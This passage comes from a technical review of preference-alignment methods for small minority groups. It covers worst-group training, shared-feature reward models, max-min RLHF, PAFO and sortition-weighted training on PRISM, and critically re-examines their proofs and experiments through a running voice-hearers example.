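Here π is the policy, L_g is its average loss on group g's comparisons, and the α_g are group weights that add up to one. The inner maximum puts the weight on whichever group has the highest loss, so minimizing over π makes that highest loss as small as possible.

At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison from the whole dataset. It multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by e raised to a number proportional to the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the policy with a step proportional to the group's new weight. Both the exponent and the step include a factor N/N_g, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. This factor is 334 for the voice-hearers and almost exactly one for the crowd, which compensates for how rarely the algorithm draws the voice-hearers' comparisons.

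Ramesh and colleagues start from the same objective for reward models. In the example, if the model gives each reply one score for everyone, the worst-off group's loss is lowest when the two replies tie. The voice-hearers have the higher loss if the referral reply scores higher, and the crowd does if the coping reply scores higher. The group weights that produce the tie are 40% and 60%, so the algorithm would reach the weight of 222 on its own. It would also produce a tie if the voice-hearers had supplied only three comparisons, split in nearly the same way, and each of those would then weigh as much as some 20,000 from the crowd. Worst-group training keeps a small group from being outweighed, but it doesn't adjust for how weak the evidence from a small sample is.

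Ramesh and colleagues avoid the compromise by adding the group's name to the prompt, which lets the policy answer the groups differently. But even if the model matches both groups' choices perfectly, the crowd's average loss is 0.61 and the voice-hearers' is 0.50, because the crowd splits 70 to 30 and the voice-hearers 80 to 20. The algorithm would treat the crowd as worst off and give it more weight. A group's loss can be high because the model neglects the group or only because its members disagree with one another, and more weight helps only with neglect.

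The method's convergence guarantee also weakens for small groups. If the loss is convex, as when only the final layer is trained, the policy's worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of N to the smallest group's size, so the example would need about 167 times as many steps as two equal groups to reach the same bound. The guarantee covers only the loss on comparisons already collected.

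Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on 300 simulated comparisons, repeating each experiment 20 times. They compared it with ordinary training and with weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. In some runs, the smaller of the two groups supplied only 20% of the data. When the groups differed only in size, the method did slightly better than inverse-size weighting in some versions and matched it in one. It had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. However, a variant with a squared loss overfitted in some of these tests and chose worse answers than ordinary training.

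They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on multiple-choice survey questions from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, the country's most popular option counted as the preferred answer and a random alternative as the rejected one. Over five runs, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the group numbers in the results follow the order in which the countries are listed, the method gave more weight to Egypt and Japan and less to China, so the country with the fewest questions was apparently not the one that needed help. These results are encouraging for groups whose answers are hard to predict, but they are weak evidence about a group outnumbered 333 to one, since the largest country here had just over twice as many questions as the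 smallest.

The effect of worst-group training can also fade in the way Byrd and Lipton described. *Contextures* (2025) includes a proof that, under certain conditions, no scheme of this kind can improve on unweighted training when a model has many more parameters than training examples, because both end in nearly the same model. *TPO* (2026) extends worst-group training to allow for uncertainty about the preferences and prompts within each group. Its loss is lowest at a finite lead of the preferred response over the rejected one, which might help the weights keep their effect.

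*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead constrains training so that the reward model is about equally accurate for every group. With one score for everybody, the two replies in the example again tie. Ranking the referral reply first is 70% accurate for the crowd and 20% for the voice-hearers, and ranking the coping reply first is 30% and 80% accurate, so only guessing is equally accurate for both. In a disagreement like this one, no choice of weights can satisfy both groups, so the voice-hearers need a separate score.

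### Why a separate model for the group is so inaccurate

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of 768 features from a small language model. As a rough rule, the error in such a score grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to comparisons. This is √(768/300) = 1.6 for the group's 300 comparisons and √(768/100,000) = 0.09 for the crowd's 100,000. Only the ratio of these two results is meaningful, and it implies that a score trained on the group's data alone would have an error about 18 times as large as the crowd's. With more weights than comparisons, the model can also usually fit all 300 judgements perfectly, including the mistaken ones, and still predict new ones badly.

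The group probably shares many of its preferences with everyone else, such as a dislike of rude or confusing replies, and it would be wasteful to learn these again from 300 comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, propose learning a few shared features from all the data and letting each group combine them in its own way. The shared features are K columns of weights in a matrix B, and group u's score uses the weight list B w_u, where w_u contains K mixing weights. With two shared features, the group has only two numbers to learn, and √(2/300) is 0.08. (Mukherjee and colleagues require the mixing weights to add up to one, so only one of the two is free.)

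### Two error bounds

Mukherjee and colleagues compare the two approaches through their error bounds. For a separate model, they cite an earlier result: with probability at least 1 − δ,

error for group u ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N_u) + λB_max²)

For shared features, they state that

error for group u ≤ C′ √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) + λB_max²)

The error is roughly the typical mistake in estimating the gap between two answers' scores. Here d is the number of original features, γ depends on how large the scores can get, λ is a small stabilising term, B_max limits the size of the weights, and C and C′ are constants. The bound for a separate model depends on N_u, the group's own number of comparisons, while the bound for shared features depends on N, the number from everyone. In the example, replacing 300 with 100,300 would make the main term about 18 times smaller.

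The shared-feature bound cannot hold in general for a small group. Suppose the crowd supplied unlimited comparisons, so that the developer knew the shared features exactly. With λ set to 1/N, as Mukherjee and colleagues suggest, the bound would fall to zero. But the developer would still have to estimate the group's mixing weights from 300 comparisons. Even if these all concerned a single pair of replies, the estimated lead would have a standard error of about 0.14 points, and no amount of crowd data could reduce it.

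The proof adds up the errors over everyone's comparisons, but wrongly moves the group's error outside the sum, as if it were the same for all groups. Without that step, the argument would at best limit the average error over the whole dataset, and the error for a group with 0.3% of the comparisons can be large without affecting that average much. Mukherjee and colleagues use the same bound to prove that their method beats separate models, so that proof fails too.

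With two groups and two shared features, the columns of B could be the two groups' own weight lists, with each group putting all its mixing weight on its own column. The best fit with shared features is then the same as the best fit with separate models, so their accuracy must also be the same. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments use two groups, with K set to 2 and 16. Any advantage from sharing features in those experiments must come from something outside this theory, perhaps from layers of the network that both groups' comparisons help to train.

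Shared features can still help a great deal under the right conditions. There have to be fewer of them than there are groups with different preferences, and the developer has to know which comparisons came from which group. A crowd stored as one anonymous mass reveals only one mixture of the features. If the developer records who made each judgement, individual annotators or clusters of them can play the part of groups, and their differences show which features people weigh differently. The error should then have one part from learning the features and another from learning the group's mixture. As a rough estimate with two features,

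√(dK/N + K/N_u) = √(1,536/100,300 + 2/300) ≈ 0.15

This is about one-eleventh of the 1.6 for a separate model. More crowd data would bring it down towards 0.08, but getting below that would require more comparisons from the group.

### Distinctions that only the group makes

Changing the mixing weights cannot add a distinction that the shared features lack. For example, voice-hearers might choose the coping reply 80% of the time when the voice is an old one, but the referral reply 80% of the time when somebody is hearing a voice for the first time. Suppose everyone in the crowd would give the same advice in both cases. With features learned from the crowd's choices, the difference in score between the two replies is then the same in both cases, whatever the mixing weights. If the two cases are equally common, the reward model gets 50% of the voice-hearers' choices right, while a model that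 made the distinction would get 80%. More comparisons from voice-hearers would not improve the reward model's accuracy if they could affect only the mixing weights.

The language model's original 768 features may well represent the difference between an old voice and a new one, even if the crowd's choices never depend on it. A developer could therefore start with the crowd-trained model and let the group's comparisons change more than the mixture. *PAFO* (2026) does this by training a reward model on everyone's comparisons, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences, and then continuing to train it on a minority's data alone. However, this approach again requires fitting many parameters to 300 judgements, so the model may memorise replies instead of learning the distinction.

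The developer needs less data if the group can say what the distinction is. It could ask voice-hearers why they chose differently, label each prompt as describing an old or a new voice, and add one feature that changes the referral reply's lead when the voice is new. With three weights to learn instead of two, the rough error rises only from 0.08 to √(3/300) = 0.10. Three hundred comparisons are enough to measure how much a known distinction matters, though far too few to search 768 features for an unknown one.

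## Experiments with simulated majority and minority groups

Researchers know a real group's preferences only from the judgements its members gave. In a simulation, they write a rule for each group, such as "always choose the shorter answer", and have a program or a language model produce the comparisons. They can then check any trained model against the rule itself, and repeat the experiment with the minority supplying 50%, 10% or 1% of the comparisons. Berber and Oğuztüzün's *Who Benefits from Alignment?* gives two more reasons for simulating: real preference data mix many influences on people's choices, and they raise privacy problems. Both reasons apply to data from voice-hearers, and a dataset that links rankings to a diagnosis is hard to share.

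### A pooled model with a shrinking minority

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with opposed tastes. One group chose answers that an elementary-school student could easily understand, and the other chose answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained one reward model on both groups' comparisons and varied the ratio of the two groups. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy a developer would have measured on a test set with the same mix of users as the training set.

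| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority | Accuracy on a test set with the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The minority loses 22 points when the ratio between the groups goes from 1:1 to 2:1, but only seven more when it goes from 2:1 to 10:1. This fits the averaging result, because a 2:1 majority already decides which answer scores higher on most pairs where the groups disagree, and a larger majority mainly widens the gap between the two scores.

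A developer could easily miss the problem, because overall accuracy is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1 even though the model now gets most of the minority's choices wrong.

The two groups made some of the same choices despite their opposed instructions. When the groups disagree about a pair, a model that gives each answer one score for everyone matches exactly one group's choice, so if they disagreed about every pair, their two accuracies would add up to 100%. At a 1:1 ratio, the accuracies add up to 137%. If both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them, perhaps because GPT-4 favoured the more correct or better-written answer under either instruction.

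### Max-min training, step by step

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed max-min training as a remedy. It starts from comparisons by annotators whose group the developer doesn't know. The developer decides how many groups to look for, say two, and sets up one reward model for each. Separately for each model, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to an annotator's choices. It assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. It then retrains each model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users, 30 from each group, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round.

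A few comparisons per person can be enough to tell which reward model fits them better. Suppose one model matches the crowd and gives the coping reply a 30% chance of winning, while the other matches the voice-hearers and gives it 80%. If someone picks the coping reply in eight of ten comparisons, those choices are about 209 times as likely under the second model as under the first.

Even so, the clustering could fail badly for a rare group. Suppose the 100,000 crowd comparisons came from 10,000 people who judged ten pairs each, and that each person had a 30% chance of choosing the coping reply in any pair. About 5% of them would choose it at least six times, which is enough to put them in the voice-hearers' cluster. That cluster would then contain about 470 crowd members and 29 of the 30 voice-hearers. A developer who recruited the voice-hearers already knows who they are, so it makes sense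 to skip the clustering and train the voice-hearers' reward model directly.

In the next stage, the policy generates answers, and each group's reward model scores them. The algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and takes one reinforcement-learning step to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. It then checks again which group scores lowest. This produces a single policy that answers everyone in the same way.

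This way of finding the worst-off group can fail because the scores of two separately trained models have no common zero. Training fixes only the differences between a model's own scores. Models that start from the same weights may stay on roughly the same scale, but the loss doesn't ensure this. If the voice-hearers' model happened to give every reply a high score, the algorithm would count the crowd as the worse-off group and train for it instead.

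Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with three pairs of opposed groups. For 50 prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's, judging by one group's preference at a time. The table shows how often the trained policy won. A figure below 50% means the training made the answers worse for that group.

| Preferences (first group / second group) | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
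|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school level / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / full of background | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

In all three experiments, pooled training at 10:1 left the minority slightly worse off than no training. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so no single difference is convincing, but the pattern is more credible because it holds across all three pairs.

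The evidence for max-min training is weaker than it looks in the table. The training set described for the clustering was split evenly between the two groups, and each pair has only one max-min result, so the fair comparison is with pooling at 1:1. Max-min training gains about one to eight points in that comparison. The experiment does not show that max-min training would have helped a minority of one in eleven.

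It is also odd that a single policy could please groups that want opposite things. If the judge applied only the two opposed instructions, the two groups' win rates would add up to about 100%. The max-min policies' win rates add up to between 110% and 118%, so these policies presumably improved on something both groups wanted, such as accuracy or fluency.

### How small the minority can be

Mukherjee and colleagues tested max-min training with smaller minorities. They first repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a small language model, GPT-2, completes film reviews. The majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. With a 20% minority, Chakraborty and colleagues had found that pooled training made the reviews positive without regard to length, while max-min training made them both positive and short. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the minority's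 results got worse as its share fell, and that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the groups anywhere near parity.

The researchers' alternative is the reward model with shared features. In the max-min version, each group's output layer, or head, takes the language model's features directly as input. The shared-feature version adds a small layer in between, trained on all the comparisons. The policy stage still optimizes for the worst-off group. The researchers assumed that the developer knows each annotator's group.

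They compared the two versions on three tasks:

- **Film reviews.** The majority wants brevity. The minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity.
- **School mathematics**, with problems from a dataset called GSM8K. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The other 80% is brevity for the majority and a patient, step-by-step explanation for the minority.
- **Dialogue.** The majority cares mostly about harmlessness and a little about helpfulness, and the minority cares only about helpfulness.

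The table gives the minority's average score under its true rule. The ideal is a policy trained on the true rules instead of on learned reward models. For film reviews and mathematics, Mukherjee and colleagues report only the minority's share, so the numbers of comparisons are estimates. The estimates are based on one comparison for each of the 25,000 reviews and roughly 7,500 problems in the standard training sets. The dialogue experiment used 10,000 prompts.

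| Task | Minority share | Minority comparisons (approximate) | Max-min | Shared features | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 250 | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 5% | 1,250 | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 10% | 2,500 | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 5,000 | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 75 | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 375 | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
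| Mathematics | 10% | 750 | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 15% | 1,125 | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 1,500 | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |
| Dialogue | 1% | 100 | −0.038 | 0.017 | 0.032 |

On film reviews, sharing features helped the minority more than supplying 20 times as many comparisons. The score with shared features was 0.687 at a 1% share, higher than the max-min score at a 20% share. This looks very encouraging for a group with 250 comparisons.

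The majority's results suggest that the minority benefited mostly from a preference for brevity that both groups shared. The majority's score measures only brevity, which also makes up 30% of the minority's score. At a 1% share, the majority's score was 0.445 with max-min training and 0.693 with shared features. If both scores measure brevity in the same way, that difference accounts for 0.074 of the minority's gain of 0.097, and more positive reviews account for only 0.023. By the same calculation, brevity accounts for the whole gain at a 20% share, where the reviews were slightly less positive than with max-min training. Voice-hearers would benefit in the same way if the crowd's comparisons taught the model to avoid rambling replies, but identifying that preference doesn't require recruiting voice-hearers.

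The same figures show a risk of max-min training. When the minority's share was 1%, the majority scored only 0.445, compared with 0.848 under the ideal policy, even though it supplied 99% of the comparisons and wanted only short reviews. This is probably because the policy kept training on the minority's reward model, which had learned from too few comparisons to be reliable. An inaccurate model for a small group can therefore make the answers worse for everyone if policy training prioritizes whichever group appears worst off.

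On mathematics, shared features had a large advantage at minority shares up to 10% but fell behind at 15% and 20%. By then the minority may have had enough comparisons to train its own head, while the shared layer still mostly reflected the majority. But the results are too erratic to give strong support to any explanation. Max-min training did worse with 375 minority comparisons than with 75, and the shared-feature score tended to fall as the minority supplied more data. The reported margins, 0.002 to 0.004, are much too small to explain these swings, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

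The dialogue experiment, with about 100 minority comparisons, is among the closest in size to a lived-experience dataset, but it gives at best weak evidence of a benefit from shared features. They raised the minority's average score by 0.055, and the margin on the max-min score alone was 0.024. The minority's win rate against the ideal policy rose only from 33% to 34%, while the majority's average score fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

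None of these experiments separates the minority's share from its number of comparisons, because the total is fixed and a smaller share always means fewer comparisons. The difference matters a lot to a developer with 300 rankings. The share does matter with pooling, but in max-min training the group's head learns only from the group's own comparisons, so adding another million from the crowd should not make it less accurate. The 20% threshold is therefore probably a threshold in the number of comparisons, perhaps several thousand on the film-review task, and would be a different share of a dataset of another size.

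### Specialists distilled into one model

*PAFO* takes the opposite approach to max-min training by trying to capture each group's preferences in one reward model, which then needs no group label when it is used. The model's input still includes a learned list of numbers for each user, called an embedding, and examples of answers that the user liked before.

Training begins with the two steps already described, first on everyone's comparisons and then on a minority's alone. These produce one specialist in what the majority wants and one for each minority group. In the last stage, called distillation, one of the minority specialists becomes the student and trains on everyone's comparisons again. For each pair, the specialist for that user's group supplies a probability that the preferred answer wins, and the student learns to match it. The full loss is

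loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss

where α sets the balance between the annotator's actual choice and the specialist's probability. The probability carries extra information, because a specialist can mark one pair as a clear win and another as nearly a tie, while the annotator's choice looks the same in both.

The experiments used two simulated populations. In DSP, 500 users judged 20 pairs of answers each, and each user always chose answers in one style. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and the rest were split equally among three minority styles (entertainment, literature and plain). The minorities therefore comprised 75 users, who made 1,500 comparisons. In Personal-LLM, 100 users judged 20 pairs each, and each user's choices followed a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users whose choices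 the others shared least, and they made 300 comparisons.

| Reward model | DSP, majority | DSP, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 78.76% | 31.47% | 87.88% | 56.67% |
| VPL (personalised) | 77.18% | 30.91% | 86.71% | 50.33% |
| GPO (personalised) | 78.22% | 33.73% | 88.82% | 34.00% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 78.40% | 69.67% | 89.29% | 70.33% |
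| P-RLHF with reweighting | 76.38% | 72.73% | 90.12% | 73.33% |
| P-RLHF, then minority data only | 49.41% | 82.73% | 74.47% | 86.67% |
| PAFO | 78.72% | 74.47% | 91.06% | 75.00% |

The pooled model's 31% on DSP does not indicate poor training. It has to give each response one score for all users, and the best ranking it could learn puts the academic style first, the business style second and the other three equal. With that ranking, a minority user's favourite would lose to the two majority styles and win half the time against the other two, for an accuracy of 25%, while majority users would average about 93%. Training the model closer to this ideal would therefore lower its accuracy for the minority.

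Minority accuracy on DSP is 31% in the table's pooled row and 73% in the reweighted row, but most of that gain came from personalisation. The reweighting was applied to P-RLHF, the personalised model that PAFO also starts from. Personalisation alone raised minority accuracy by 38 points. Reweighting added three more but lowered majority accuracy by two. PAFO added five points and left majority accuracy almost unchanged.

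The weights were also mild, between 1.1 and 1.3. For a minority with 15% of the comparisons, a weight of 1.3 raises its share of the total weight to less than 19%. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen with a much larger weight, such as the 222 that 300 voice-hearer comparisons would need to balance 100,000 from the crowd.

Personalisation did not always help. VPL infers a hidden description of each user, and GPO learns to infer preferences from a few examples. On DSP, neither did much better for the minority than pooling, and on Personal-LLM, both did worse. *PAFO* attributes such failures to the imbalance in the data, but P-RLHF was trained on the same data and did far better, so how a model takes in information about the user must matter too.

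For a small lived-experience dataset, the most interesting result is from continued training on the minority's comparisons alone, which the paper presents as a failure. With only 300 comparisons, this training raised the minority's accuracy on Personal-LLM from 70% to 87%. The majority's accuracy fell by 15 points, which rules the model out for general use. That drop would matter less if the developer used the model only for people who said they belonged to the minority. PAFO gives up much of the minority's gain to serve users whose group is unknown, and its lead over reweighting on Personal-LLM is five of the minority's 300 test comparisons.

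The test comparisons came from the same simulated users as the training comparisons, so the results show how well a model predicts further choices by users it was trained on. The experiments do not cover new users, such as a voice-hearer who opens the chatbot for the first time and has no embedding or history of liked answers.

### Losing the group's signal in policy training

Even an accurate reward model for the group may have little effect if the policy's training algorithm weakens the reward model's scores. In group relative policy optimization, the "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the batch's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

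In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that this step can suppress a minority's signal. In their example, an answer scores one if it satisfies the user and zero if it doesn't. If a fraction p of the answers satisfy a given group, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). That is 1.00 for a group satisfied half the time, but 0.60 for a group satisfied 10% or 90% of the time. Users who are hard to please therefore have less influence on each update, even if they supply as many prompts as everyone else.

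Their remedy is to replace the batch's average and standard deviation with running values from all earlier answers for the same group of users. This does not correct the imbalance in the example, as they claim it does, because the calculation there already uses the group's own average and standard deviation. The new formula therefore gives 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00 again. The remedy makes a difference when batches are small. With four answers per batch and a 10% success rate, 66% of batches contain only failures. The usual method makes no update from those batches, because every answer's score equals the batch average, whereas the new one makes all four answers less likely.

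A policy that nearly always writes referral replies would produce many batches for voice-hearers that contain only those replies. Their scores would differ slightly with the wording, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Training would then refine the wording of referral replies, since these batches would contain no coping replies to reinforce.

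Wang and colleagues tested their method on real viewing histories by having a language model pick the film that a person watched next. They sorted the viewers into ten clusters by age, sex and occupation. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed only from 12.5 points to 11.3. The gain disappeared when they assigned viewers to clusters at random. The results support keeping separate statistics for meaningful groups, but they are weak evidence that this protects minorities in particular. Another limitation is that the reward was based only on whether the model picked the right film.

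### What simulated groups leave out

Most of these simulated groups are far more uniform than real ones. Every DSP user with a taste for literature always picks the literary answer, so a perfect model could reach 100% accuracy. But if voice-hearers choose the coping reply 80% of the time, no model whose only information about a user is their group can exceed 80% on that kind of pair. A developer who saw 75% might wrongly conclude that the model had yet to learn a quarter of the group's preferences. Personal-LLM users differ from one another, but each mostly follows one of the ten reward models. The minority there probably consists of users who follow one or two unusual models, which makes it a strange stand-in for people who share an illness.

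The simulated users in the film-review, mathematics and DSP experiments also never make mistakes. They don't get tired, misread a reply or change their minds, so a reward model that memorises their choices memorises no errors. This makes the methods that rely most on a few comparisons, such as heavy weighting and continued training on the minority alone, look better than they are. The jump from 70% to 87% with 300 comparisons might be much smaller with real rankings.

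The differences between simulated groups may also be more obvious than those that matter to people with lived experience. In one DSP example, the user asks for three things that a successful job hunt requires, and the preferred answer is in rhyme. Anyone can tell that answer from a list of professional tips, and a language model's features can also separate the two. A voice-hearer's choice may depend on whether the man in the prompt has heard the voice for fifteen years or since Tuesday, which could be a difference of two or three words.

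The simulated groups mostly have the same preferences on every subject. Someone who wants short film reviews wants them all short, so each comparison shows how the group differs. But voice-hearers might agree with the crowd on nine prompts out of ten. Only about 30 of their 300 comparisons would then show where they differ, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which 30.

Berber and Oğuztüzün looked at differences between topics. They created 5,000 synthetic people with characteristics drawn from US census figures, pooled 50,000 of their comparisons about everyday worries, and used these to train a language model with DPO. On a scale from zero to one, the improvement was 0.075 smaller for social problems than for financial ones. The effect of education was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.0008 per unit of their education scale. The judge was the same language model they had trained,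 and they did not check the synthetic preferences against those of real people, so the difference between topics could reflect the model's own tendencies.

Pooling could also work better than these simulations suggest if the two groups judge prompts on different topics. The simulated minority usually judges the same sort of prompts as the majority, which is the worst case for pooling. If real crowd data contain few comparisons about hearing voices, 300 comparisons from voice-hearers might affect the reward model's scores on that topic much more than their share of the dataset implies.

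## Experiments that select or reweight real raters

To test selection or weighting with real people, researchers need to know who made each comparison, but most preference datasets record little about their annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (PRISM) is the main exception. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about the participant's values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

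The participant wrote the opening message, and up to four models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. This produced 68,371 scored answers from 21 models. Researchers can turn the scores into comparisons by taking two answers to the same message and treating the one with the higher score as preferred.

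PRISM links each score by ID to the rater's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, level of English, and countries of birth and residence. It also includes samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly match the census. Researchers can therefore study how different raters would have changed a model without recruiting new ones, which is why so many studies rely on the same 1,500 people. The survey did not ask about health or disability, so researchers cannot select or reweight voice-hearers as a group, even though a participant might have mentioned hearing voices when describing their values in their own words.

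Kirk and colleagues used the data for a selection experiment without any training. They let a panel choose the language model it rated highest on average, then calculated how well that choice suited other people. Small panels tended to choose worse models than large ones. In the US sample, models chosen by panels of 100 men suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Models chosen by panels of 100 white people appeared to suit the population better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but they left non-white participants worse off.

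### A panel drawn by lottery

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to test sortition, the kind of lottery used to pick members of citizens' assemblies. The researchers set quotas so that a panel of 145 raters would resemble US adults on seven characteristics. A lottery then chose among the panels that met the quotas. Its algorithm maximizes the lowest chance of selection that any rater has, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters whose characteristics are scarce in the pool but needed to fill a quota are much more likely to be selected than raters from oversupplied groups.

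The researchers applied the lottery in two ways. They drew one panel and trained only on its comparisons, and they also trained on everybody's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. Let L_i be the average loss on rater i's comparisons, π_i that rater's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel:

panel loss = (1/k) Σ_(i in panel) L_i

weighted loss = (1/k) Σ_(all i) π_i L_i

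Rater i appears in the panel with probability π_i, so the panel loss averaged over all possible draws equals the weighted loss. A rater with a 40% chance of selection counts four times as much as one with a 10% chance. Since L_i is an average, making more comparisons doesn't give a rater more weight.

An earlier version of the paper gives the details. The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes, using DPO instead of a reward model. They tested the models on 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, and five versions of each Llama model answered all 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question, repeating the ranking five times. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. The number of passes is calculated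 from the sizes of the datasets.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average passes through the data | Share of rival answers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.2% |

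In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The model trained on the panel alone beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. The ranking was the same for the two smaller Llama models.

### Why the panel beat the weighted pool

It is surprising that the panel did so much better, since the two losses are equal on average. One possible reason is luck, because that average is over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, and the researchers trained on only one. The reported intervals account for variation between questions, but not for the chance that another 145 people would have produced a worse model. That chance could be large, because Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 PRISM participants often disagreed about which language model was best. Equal average losses also don't guarantee equally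 good models, because training on an average of many panels is different from training on each panel and averaging the results.

Repetition could also explain the gap. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset and about 20 through the panel's, so the panel model's parameters moved 17% further from their starting point than the weighted model's. When the researchers cut the panel model's training to 2,200 updates to equalise the distance, its lead over the weighted model shrank only from 11.3 points to 10.8. But the panel model had still been trained on each comparison about 12 times. The model trained on PRISM's US sample, another small dataset with many repetitions, came second, so repetition explains the results about as well as representativeness does. None of the five models was trained on 145 raters drawn without quotas for the same number of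 updates, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The weighted model also had a slight disadvantage because the software rescaled the weights within each batch of about 33 comparisons. Rescaling would completely cancel the weight of a comparison that was alone in its batch, and it still weakens the weights slightly in a batch of 33.

The evidence that the panel model reflects US values is also weak. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no US adult checked the verdicts. It ranked the longer of two answers higher 53.7% of the time. That effect is too weak to explain the panel's lead, but it is larger than the weighted model's advantage of 52.0% to 48.0%, so a small difference in length might produce that advantage. The quotas also did not cover country, and only 56 of the 145 panel members had taken part from the United States. PRISM's own US sample did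 worse on principles written by Americans, perhaps partly because it was matched to the census on only three characteristics. Still, this result makes it hard to credit the panel's success to its resemblance to the US public.

The later version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds tests with other weighting formulas, other panel sizes and a second dataset. It calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". Selection still gave the best result on PRISM, but weighting became more competitive where selection would have discarded much of the better data. Selection would probably have the same drawback for a developer with 300 comparisons from voice-hearers and 100,000 careful ones from the crowd, because the crowd's comparisons also teach the model to be clear and accurate.

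### Training on one social group's ratings

PRISM participants chose their own subjects, so changing the raters also changes the prompts. Women and non-binary people, for instance, raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by having everyone rate answers from the same pool of 1,761, all responding to prompts about gender. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from an uncensored language model, which was sometimes given instructions such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

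The groups differed moderately in their ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, based on an odds ratio of 0.821. At that ratio, if half the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, but the two groups did not detectably differ on toxicity. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

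The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated this with seven language models and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini scored the new answers.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
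| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

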